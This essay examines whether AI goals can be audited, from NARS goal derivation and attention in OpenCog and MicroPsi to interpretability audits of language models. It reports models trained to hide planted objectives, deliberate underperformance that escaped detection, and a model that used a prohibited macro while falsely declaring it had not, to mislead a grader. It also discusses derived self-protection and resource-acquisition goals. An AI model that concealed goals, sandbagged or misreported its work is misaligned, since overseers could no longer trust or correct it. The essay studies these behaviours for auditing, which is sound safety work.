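Knowledge can matter even more. Suppose the staff add breaking the fire regulations as an anti-goal, Xu's term for an event the system should avoid. The anti-goal has the values (1.0, 0.9), and the robot believes, at (0.9, 0.9), that propping the door open breaks the regulations. Under Xu's rules, it derives an aversion to propping the door open, with the values (0.9, 0.729), which is equivalent to a goal with a frequency of 0.1 and the same confidence. Merging this with the other three goals lowers the frequency to 0.7 and the expectation to 0.68, so the robot does not prop the door open.

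A second robot has the same three written goals and the same written anti-goal, but it has never learned that the regulations cover fire doors. Its expectation stays at 0.86, and it props the door open. This one missing belief accounts for the robots' different behaviour, and it is the kind of ignorance Wang warned Muehlhauser about.

### What an auditor would have seen

An auditor who read only the goals the staff had entered would have found nothing wrong, because all three are sensible and none mentions a door.

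An auditor who read the whole desire table would have done much better. The system itself had written an entry there for the propped door, with an expectation of 0.79 and then 0.84, so the auditor could have stepped in before the third derivation. This counts in favour of NARS, and Wang's argument doesn't refute it.

But reading the whole table takes much more work than reading three sentences. In Wang's specification, every statement in the system has a desire value, since any of them might become a goal later. An auditor could easily sort the entries by expectation. It would be harder to tell which would cross the threshold next, because the goals that NARS derives at a given moment depend on the belief it has selected at that moment, as Wang explains in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Two copies of the robot with the same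 memory could reach the door at different times, or one might never reach it.

The totals can also be wrong. Because the lists of input numbers have a maximum length, NARS may not detect that two long derivations share an input. It would then count the same evidence twice, and the auditor would see a stronger desire than the robot's experience justified.

An auditor would need to inspect the beliefs as well as the goals, because some beliefs may rest on very little evidence. NARS can form a belief from a single coincidence, such as hot meals arriving just after someone propped open the door. If the robot observed both events with a confidence of 0.9, the induction rule in Wang's specification gives the belief a frequency of 1 and a confidence of about 0.45. The goal the robot derives from that belief has an expectation of 0.70. The robot wouldn't act on that alone, but 0.70 is already much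 of the way from 0.5, which represents indifference, to the threshold for acting.

### When a means becomes an end

So far, the robot wants the door open only because that helps with its other goals. In NARS, this connection can lapse.

The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" in 1937 for motives that outlive the purpose they first served. Wang builds this property into NARS. When the system derives a child goal from a parent, it doesn't permanently maintain the relation between them. It processes the child independently, and the two compete for its time like any other goals. A subroutine in an ordinary program, by contrast, runs only as part of the routine that called it. If the hospital moved its meals to another robot, the first robot's desire to prop open the door would not automatically lose the support it had gained from delivering meals.

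Wang gives two reasons for this in *The self-organization of goals*. A system with limited resources would waste a lot of effort if it kept every link between goals and consulted them all each time it acted. A child goal may also remain useful after its parent has gone, because other goals need it or the parent is likely to return. He points out that people do the same when they play games and listen to music for their own sake, whatever purpose these activities first had, and that many of the highest achievers in science or sport care more about the activity than about what it brings them.

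The child goal may also come to conflict with its parent goal, which Wang calls "goal alienation". For example, the robot could keep propping open the door after building work had made that route the slower one. His teaching notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, describe goal alienation as inevitable for a system with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Designers could try to keep derived goals in line with the original ones by letting the system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with them. Wang accepts that this is possible but says the resulting system would have no intelligence at all. That seems too strong, because his case against keeping the links between goals is mostly about the computing resources required, and these depend on how much the system checks. A system might check its ten strongest derived goals against the original ones every night and still adapt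 during the day. Such checks would not guarantee consistency, but they would catch some goals that no longer served the original ones.

An alienated goal still came from a parent goal and a belief, so people can influence it through both, and Wang doesn't conclude that intelligent machines are bound to get out of control. He also thinks that a worrying goal's strength matters more than its presence. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) accepts that an AI will very likely derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. But he argues that everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs, and that the solution is to keep such goals from becoming dominant, since preventing them from forming is unrealistic. An auditor who took this advice would check how the desire value of a goal such as acquiring resources compared with the others and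 whether it was rising, rather than raise the alarm whenever such a goal appeared.

### What knowing the final goal still tells you

Muehlhauser agreed that an advanced AI would change its instrumental goals, which it adopts as means to other ends, but he expected it to keep its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. He relied on Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future. The agent therefore has a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them.

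Muehlhauser also agreed that nobody could predict exactly what an AI would do from its final goals alone. But he thought people could predict where its actions would lead, and more confidently the more knowledge and resources it had. In his example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to finish *Super Mario Bros* in half an hour would almost certainly succeed, even though nobody could say which buttons it would press. Similarly, people could be confident that Deep Blue would win without being able to predict its moves.

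The two men were partly talking about different predictions, since Muehlhauser was predicting the result and Wang was concerned with everything the system might do on the way. An auditor at the hospital can be fairly sure that a capable robot will deliver the medicines on time, but would also want to know about the fire door, which the final goal doesn't cover. Muehlhauser worried about this gap too. He thought nobody knew how to tell a superintelligent machine what people want, so it would achieve its goal with many unintended consequences.

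Bostrom and Wang disagree about whether final goals keep controlling an agent's behaviour. Bostrom's argument concerns an agent that drops its means when they stop being useful. NARS does not work like this. It could derive the goal of preserving its original goals, but that would be one more derived goal competing with the rest. The simplest of Bostrom's three ways to predict an AI's behaviour is to expect it to pursue the goal its programmers chose. This also depends on the programmers having built a goal system that pursues that goal stably, which Wang denies they can do for an intelligent machine.

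Even Bostrom allows that an agent might deliberately change its final goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep a promise, or because it wants to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of its goals because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth, which is similar to Wang's reasoning about limited resources.

When Wang objected that conclusions about AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, had little to do with NARS, Muehlhauser answered that his definition of AI covered both, because both could use resources efficiently to achieve goals. That is true, but it doesn't show that both would protect their final goals. Wang's argument is stronger for NARS, whose rules for deriving and merging goals allow the drift he describes. But Muehlhauser is right that knowing a capable agent's final goals is valuable if the agent keeps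 its subgoals subordinate to them, and Wang's point about ignorance matters less as such an agent learns more.

Wang's broader claim, that every intelligent system must resemble NARS in this respect, comes largely from his definition of intelligence. Neither man offered an experiment to settle it. The written goals are informative even without a guarantee, as Wang accepts when he says that the initial goals matter. An auditor who knew the hospital robot's three goals and its three beliefs about the door could have used a pocket calculator to predict what it would do.

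### The chess program that brought its queen out

Everything in the hospital example was stored somewhere in memory, but a system can also behave as if it had a goal that it doesn't store.

The designer of a chess program once complained to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing like it was written in the rival program. By Goertzel's test, getting the queen out early was an implicit goal of the program, because it was a simple and natural way to describe what the program did.

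Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, first points out that a chess program's goals may not all appear in its text, because the running system can write new ones into its memory. For example, the program might have a rule to bring out the piece with the highest current rating, which early in the game could regularly be the queen. The goal "deploy the queen" would then appear in memory during play. Cummins finds this case boring, but it helps an auditor, who could find the goal by reading the memory at the right moment.

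In his next case, the goal never appears in memory. The program considers its least valuable pieces first and considers the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move, which should keep the queen from moving early. But its designer was thinking of the middle and end of the game and made it score aggressive moves highly. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects the other pieces' moves and reaches the queen far too soon. To find the cause, an auditor would have to study the order in which the program considers moves and how it scores them.

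Or the cause may lie partly outside the program. Suppose it uses poor tactics to fight for the centre of the board, and good opponents respond in a way that leaves only the queen to protect its knights. Cummins says that the goal is then in the opponents' play. The program's tactics are still at fault, but they have nothing to do with the queen, so someone who read them without considering how opponents would respond would probably miss the problem. Watching a few games against strong players would quickly reveal it.

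Cummins also distinguishes a rule that a system stores in memory from one that it merely carries out. If the program contained the instruction to deploy the queen early, the programmer would believe in early deployment but the machine would not, because it would have no representation of the rule to reason about or test against evidence. Every cognitive architecture depends on instructions of this kind to process its goals. One example is the formula that NARS uses to calculate the confidence of a derived goal. The formula never appears among the goal sentences, but in the hospital example it determined whether the robot acted after two derivations or three.

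Dennett's story shows that a program's habit can be regular enough for an opponent to exploit even though no stored goal produces it. But the story is an anecdote about a flaw in one old program, so it doesn't show how much of a modern architecture's behaviour has causes other than stored goals.

### Should people expect more of a machine than of each other?

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, extends this kind of doubt to general AI. Minai argues that an agent's behaviour emerges from its internal state and its surroundings together, and that both are too complex for anyone to foresee every situation. The agent's values emerge in the same way and may change as it learns. They would also influence how it perceives and understands a situation and what drives it, so an auditor could not read them in one place.

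Minai argues that an agent that is aligned with everyone, explainable and trustworthy is "no more realistic" than a human being with the same qualities. He thinks people should settle for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone it affects finds acceptable almost all the time. In his view, a useful agent, even a robot waiter, needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, among other things. The same abilities would allow the agent to deceive or disobey people, and any "factory settings" for good behaviour could weaken with experience.

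This position paper argues mostly by analogy with people and animals. The analogy supports Wang up to a point. Knowing what a colleague wants greatly helps us predict what they will do, but only if we also have some idea of what they believe. Minai's remedy, which is close to Wang's, is for an agent to learn values in stages from the start, as children do, so that they become part of its character before it grows very capable.

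The analogy is weaker for inspection, because an auditor can open a NARS system's memory and find a half-formed plan with an expectation of 0.84, which nobody can do with a colleague. Minai also rules out a very demanding standard, an agent that is explainable and trustworthy and suits everyone. A hospital would benefit from much less, such as a warning about the fire door before the robot reached it. Minai does not discuss systems that store their goals as readable items, and so gives no particular reason to think such a warning is impossible.

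## The case that learned systems can be inspected too

A trained network has no line in memory about a fire door. Interpretability researchers accept this, but they think the network can still be inspected. Anyone who runs a network can record every number it computes. Working out what the numbers mean is hard, but since 2025 researchers have recovered plans from them, along with some goals that other researchers had planted.

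These numbers are mostly activations, which a network computes afresh for each input, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. If a goal guides the network, it should leave some trace in the activations as the network selects an action. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register to illustrate the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description. Its function is to add, its algorithm is to add digits from right to left and carry, and its machinery may be gears or silicon. They observe that interpretability researchers have mostly studied the machinery and have only begun on the algorithms. A goal belongs to the level of function, which researchers have studied least, so its trace may be harder to find than other things.

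An observer could infer an agent's goal from behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that this works in principle if the observer sees everything, the agent pursues its goal perfectly, and the observer can put the agent in any situation. Few real cases come close to meeting these conditions, so the paper also reads plans from the internals of a navigating agent.

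### A plan inside a puzzle-playing network

Some of the clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, trying moves and strengthening whatever earned reward. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure.

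Bush and colleagues suspected that it planned anyway, and they looked for the plan with linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. In each layer, this network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. From those numbers alone, one probe had to predict which way the next box to leave the square would go (up, down, left or right), or that no box would ever leave it. For each of the five answers k, it computes

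score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 activations and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The answer with the highest score wins.

A probe that predicts well may have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. To check for this, the team also trained probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. When the team drew the activation probes' predictions on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the team made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, which is consistent with the network still searching during those steps.

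None of this proves that the network uses the plan, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed the network's behavior. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and the weights for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the player's own path succeeded in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's path in 56–81%. Edits of similar size taken from untrained probes succeeded in 28–34% of cases for the player's path and 4–32% for a box's path.

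In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design in more detail. Its layers contain 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. The team inspected all 96 and concluded that 59 carried the plan. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Erasing what those 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Part of that gap comes from erasing more channels, but erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

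So an auditor who knows where to look can read this plan almost as directly as an entry in a goal store. Editing the channels directly also worked better than making edits based on probes. For the player's own movements, direct edits produced the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had partly relied on channels that correlated with the plan but had no causal effect, which is a reason for caution about probes in general.

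They also compared the values the network represents with what its training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the network does not represent a long route as worth less than a short one. It tends to take short routes because it extends its plans a few squares at a time, from the boxes and from the targets, and a short route usually joins up first. The team used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early, the preference for short routes is a habit that no stored quantity represents. In this case the researchers found the cause by looking inside the network, and they would have inferred the wrong cause from the written training objective.

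However, both teams already knew that the network's goal was to put boxes on targets. They found out how it pursued that goal on a small board, and Taufeeque and colleagues still could not label 21 of the channels. An auditor usually has to inspect a language model with billions of weights and doesn't know which goal to look for.

### Putting activations into words

A probe answers only the question its maker thought to ask. For unknown goals, an auditor needs methods that suggest what to ask about.

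One of these is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of "features" and describes each activation as a mixture of a few of them. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic used such features to study its model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A feature for "ends in 91" had been active before the tool ran, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. The model had evidently computed the sum itself and used its own result.

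But the dictionary is fixed, so it misses any concept it has no feature for. Other researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. In its main example, researchers had trained another model to play a game in which it got users to guess the word "tree" without using the word in its own messages. From that model's activations, the oracle produced both the aim of the game and the secret word.

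Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other, which sees only the text, turns it back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to make the error

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, on the theory that a text from which the activation can be rebuilt must contain much of what was in it. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

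The explanations can be edited too. In one test, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the model's activations, converted both versions back to activations, and added the difference to the model's original activations. Odd answers became much more common. Because the edit didn't ask for odd numbers, this is good evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the choice. A similar edit, from "rabbit" to "mouse", changed the planned rhyme of a couplet only about half the time.

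The explanations also contain made-up details. In the couplet example, one quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words.

### Hunting for a planted goal

Researchers can test such tools by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted the model to pursue whatever a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges, and it can have biases that the language model learns to exploit.

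Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted the goal in two stages. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases, supposedly shared by all reward models. Some biases were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. An auditor who noticed chocolate in every recipe had found only a symptom, and to win had to find the one motive behind all the odd habits.

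*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which four teams of people tried to find a concealed goal in a trained network, and three succeeded. This showed that auditors could recover such a goal, which many people would have doubted. But four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and no team could try again once it knew the answer.

Anthropic therefore replaced the people with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate how well it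 performs.

Both interpretability tools and data search were important to those wins, and the tools may have been little more than another way to search the data. Sparse features had helped only when researchers trained the autoencoder on text that included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their natural language autoencoder on general text and gave some agents no access to the model's training data. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations of the model's activations, and found that they described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12–15%, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

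That is a large relative gain, but about six in seven audits still failed. Success also depended on reading the right part of the network. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Agents with access to the invented documents found them almost at once with an ordinary search, which suggests that developers should start with the training data. But if a goal arose by accident, there might be no document that reveals it.

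### Fifty-six models

A result for one planted goal is weak evidence about others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or steering conversations so that the user becomes attached to it. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents about the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

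With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It has another AI write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. There, a model may produce things it has learned to withhold as an assistant. Tools that read or changed activations did worse overall. Steering the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

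Sparse features helped a lot in some cases. For one type of model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's score from 1 successful run in 16 to 8 in 16. But for a model that cheated at programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the features indicated only the format of programming problems, and the agents failed to conclude that the model was cheating. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it. For these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

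Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead trained models to describe themselves. They implanted known behaviours in several hundred copies of one model, then trained one small set of extra weights, an adapter, that made any copy it was added to state its implanted behaviour. With this adapter, the agent succeeded on 59% of the AuditBench runs. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench now reports 58.0% for its own best tool, so the lead is slight.

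They also tried the adapter on a replica of Marks and colleagues' model. The replica reported 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported that it was trying to please reward models, which is what someone auditing its goals would most need to know.

A wrong report from an introspection adapter can look just like a right one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested these adapters on seven hidden behaviours, and their success ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where they failed completely, they reported a behaviour the model did not have more than 95% of the time.

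### Checking the readings

A natural language autoencoder has the same problem in a subtler form. If its two copies both used "reward" to mean penalty and "penalty" to mean reward, they would rebuild activations as well as before, but every reader would be misled. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show that an explanation is true, because the score doesn't depend on what the words mean to people. The only remedy is to test the method on cases where someone already knows the answer.

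Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built several such tests. In one, a small language model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then a last question with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they ran it again without the square to check whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to decide whether it had, using only the autoencoder's explanation. Scores improved early in the autoencoder's training and then levelled off. On another test, which involved dating extracts from old books, longer training eventually made the explanations less useful even while reconstruction kept improving, as Denamganaï's proof suggests can happen.

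Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer. People or programs reading the explanations could recover little of this, so the information seems to get lost when the model writes its explanation. At least for hints, these results count against Bazzani and Mossing's suspicion that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

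Either way, this is a serious gap for anyone looking for goals, because attributing a goal to a system largely means predicting what it would do in different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether AI predictors could tell if a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of three tools that read activations improved on simply reading the transcript. Among the edits that did change behaviour, the autoencoder's explanations clearly named the cause for only 0.6%.

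An auditor who misses a behaviour may sometimes be looking for one that the model barely shows, so the benchmark's models need checking as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. This doesn't overturn Sheshadri and colleagues' results, because their own tests had found every behaviour in the larger models behind their main scores.

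### Goals that nobody planted

Planted goals are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, while a goal that emerged gradually throughout training could be spread much more widely. Shenoy and colleagues report one of the few relevant measurements. Their adapter normally looks for behaviours added after its own training, and 22–26% of its reports on two such behaviours were correct. When the behaviour had been in the underlying model all along, as a natural goal might be, only 8–10% were correct, compared with zero without the adapter.

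How hard a model hides its goal also matters. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide this. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. By contrast, when researchers at the UK AI Security Institute hid models that deliberately underperformed on tests, ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter later gave a weak signal on those models, reporting deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, against 15.8% for comparable models that didn't deliberately underperform.

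With success rates like these, a clean audit is only mildly reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds such goals 59% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, that chance falls to about 29%. With the 22.2% average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, it falls only to about 44%. Goals that arise naturally may be even harder to find, and real methods do raise false alarms.

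### What a goal list gives, and what it can't

A person who opens a NARS memory can see the goal, its strength and every other stored goal within seconds. If there is no entry about a door, they can be sure that the system has not stored a goal about one. Nobody can yet get any of this from a language model. An auditor instead gets a list of suspicions, some of them false, and has to check each by other means. Producing the list also takes a lot of computation, since a natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it describes. Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every part of a long transcript.

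An auditor can find evidence in a network of things that nobody wrote down. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The autoencoder's explanations referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A list of the model's intended goals would not have helped, because no one had intended this behavior.

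In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was given a training task that prohibited macros, which are small stored routines. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it hadn't. It gave no reason in its output, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. If this had happened in an architecture with a goal store, an auditor could have found "mislead the grader" there only if the system had derived that goal and saved it.

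## How far attention and drives decide which goals take effect

A stored goal explains an agent's behaviour only when the system selects it, and a goal can stay in memory for days without affecting anything the agent does. OpenCog, MicroPsi and LIDA all hold more than they can act on at once, so each needs a way to select what gets computing time or control of the next action. Goertzel and Pitt warned that other processes might push an agent away from its written goals. How much this matters depends on how the system makes that selection.

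### OpenCog's market for attention

OpenCog stores goals, facts and procedures together as Atoms in the Atomspace, and there are too many for its processes to examine them all. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle', Pitt and colleagues, 2009) describes how it chooses among them. An Atom's short-term importance measures how urgent it is now, and its long-term importance measures how much it is worth keeping in memory. Each is a balance in its own artificial currency. The Atoms with the most short-term importance make up the "attentional focus".

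According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), all of the system's cognitive processes use short-term importance, along with their own criteria, to choose which Atoms to work on. A goal Atom with low short-term importance therefore gets little attention, however clear its wording is.

The total amount of each currency normally stays fixed, so an Atom can gain currency only when others lose it. An auditor who sees a goal with a balance of 40 can't tell whether that is high without checking the other balances.

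The balances change in repeated cycles. For Atom i with short-term importance sᵢ, the system first calculates

new sᵢ = sᵢ − rent + wages.

When a process such as the logical reasoner finds an Atom useful, it sends the Atom a "stimulus", and a central bank pays the Atom wages in return. In a memory test, the Atoms in the pattern to be recalled share one pot of wages, and all the others share a second pot of the same size. If 10 Atoms out of 1,000 belong to the pattern, each of those 10 receives 99 times as much as an Atom outside it.

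Rent depends on how an Atom's balance compares with m, the highest recent balance:

rent = R × max(0, log(20sᵢ / m) / 2)

R is the basic rate. Rent is zero for an Atom with a twentieth of the highest balance or less. With natural logarithms, it is 1.50R for an Atom at the maximum and 1.15R for one at half the maximum. Rent therefore lowers the importance of anything that no process has found useful lately. If the teacher has left the room, the goal of pleasing the teacher may become less important for a while, which is probably what a designer would want.

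The system also learns which Atoms tend to be important together. A "Hebbian" link between two Atoms has a weight c, which estimates how likely one is to be in the focus when the other is. For Atoms with positive balances, the new weight is

c′ = d × q + (1 − q) × c,  where q = (sᵢ / m) × (sⱼ / m)

and d is a setting. Finally, Atoms spread importance along these links:

v′ = D v

Here v lists each Atom's importance as a share of the total, and each column of the matrix D shows how one Atom divides its share between itself and its neighbours. A cap limits how much an Atom can pass on. In one version, only Atoms in the focus spread importance. In another, any Atom may spread it, with a probability that rises with the Atom's own importance.

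An invented example shows how this can change which goal a robot pursues. A preschool robot has the goals "please the teacher" and "learn new facts", and a new toy is in view. The Atoms for the two goals and the toy are all in the focus, and the toy is linked to the learning goal but not to the teacher goal. The table gives each Atom's share before and after one round of spreading, for two possible weights of that link.

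| Atom | Before | After, link 0.2 | After, link 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please the teacher | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learn new facts | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| New toy | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Pleasing the teacher remains the more important goal when the link is weaker. Strengthening the link makes learning more important, so the robot goes to investigate the toy, even though the wording of both goals is unchanged.

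The link could easily have grown that much in a single moment of shared attention. Suppose its weight was 0.2 at an earlier moment when the toy and the learning goal each had half the highest recent balance. Then q is 0.25, and with d set to 1 the new weight is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4.

However, attention depends partly on the goals. Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, explain that importance is meant to flow to Atoms that help the system act on its goals. If it always did, an auditor could largely ignore attention. But *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) describes the spreading method as a crude, low-compute approximation to the best allocation, which would take far too much computation to find. OpenCog's goals therefore guide its attention only roughly.

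### An experiment with a cluttered memory

Harrigan and colleagues used a small puzzle to test whether attention allocation helped OpenCog's reasoner. Given facts about who smokes and who is friends with whom, the reasoner had to estimate each person's chance of getting cancer. It did this adequately, but attention allocation helped little. The team suspected this was because the puzzle contained no irrelevant facts to ignore.

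In a follow-up, *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) cluttered the puzzle with invented smokers, each linked to five more invented people. The reasoner was more likely to start from Atoms with high short-term importance. When it reached a surprising conclusion, such as that someone was much more likely to smoke than average, it raised that conclusion's importance, and some of the increase spread to related Atoms. Each cycle consisted of five inference steps and one round of attention updates.

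The team averaged the results over 100 runs. With attention allocation, the number of cycles the reasoner took to reach the right conclusions varied somewhat erratically but stayed in about the same range as the clutter grew. Without it, the reasoner failed to reach them once there was appreciable clutter, though it would have succeeded eventually, after a huge amount of time.

The reasoner had the same facts and logic in both conditions, so attention determined whether it reached a conclusion. That effect depended partly on settings unrelated to any goal. For example, the team capped the focus at 30 Atoms because the earlier rule sometimes admitted so many that irrelevant facts slowed the reasoner down.

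This was a toy problem with no competing goals, so it is only indirect evidence about which goals take effect. But OpenCog uses the same reasoner to work out subgoals, and any agent that has run for a while will have a cluttered memory. If the reasoner never reaches the fact that shouting upsets the teacher, the goal of pleasing the teacher won't stop the robot from shouting.

### Goals that attention creates

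Attention can also help create goals. When a group of Atoms repeatedly becomes important together, OpenCog can make a new node for the group, which the reasoner can then treat as a single concept. In their paper on Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, Goertzel and colleagues write that programmers can supply top-level goals, but that concept formation and attention allocation could also create them. They think a combination is probably appropriate, and they want Hyperon to support designs ranging from strongly goal-driven agents to self-organizing networks with no built-in notion of a goal.

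A top-level goal that Hyperon created for itself would at least be in the Atomspace, where an auditor could look for it, though it might not have an English name. Goertzel expects other goals to arise implicitly. He draws on David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver), whose doctoral thesis treats intelligence as a network that keeps reorganizing itself. Such a network may act for a time as if it were maximizing something, and then that goal dissolves and another replaces it. Goertzel sees this in himself, since he often redefines or abandons his goals while pursuing them.

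The paper describes plans for a system still under development, so it doesn't show how much of Hyperon's behaviour unwritten goals would explain. To find such a goal, an auditor would have to watch what the system did, or notice that a group of Atoms stayed important when no written goal required it.

### How MicroPsi settles on a motive

MicroPsi has far fewer things competing for control, because all its motives come from a short list of built-in drives. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach 2016), a motive combines the urge from one of these drives with a situation that the agent has learned will satisfy it. The agent also remembers the situations that led up to the satisfying one, which can serve as a plan.

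Several motives may be active at once, and the agent selects one as its intention and acts on it. Bach lists four influences on this choice: how strong each urge is relative to the others, whether there is an opportunity to satisfy it, how likely the agent is to succeed, and a "selection threshold". The threshold gives the current motive an advantage over the others. Without it, an agent with two similarly strong needs might set off for food, turn back for company as soon as that urge became slightly stronger, and never reach either.

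Suppose an agent is looking for food, and its motive to find food has a strength of 0.6 while its motive to find company has a strength of 0.7. If the threshold adds 0.2 to the current motive, food scores 0.8 and the agent keeps looking for it. If the threshold adds only 0.05, food scores 0.65 and the agent looks for company instead. The agent's hunger and loneliness are the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only the drives could not tell which goal it would pursue.

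Adding the threshold to the current motive is a simplification for this example, and the other influences could easily outweigh the threshold. If the agent expected to find food nine times in ten but company only half the time, and multiplied each urge by its chance of success, food would score 0.54 and company 0.35. It would keep looking for food even without the threshold. These expectations come from experience. In his work on personality, Bach also gives the agent a running average of its past successes and failures, which it uses to judge how much risk to take.

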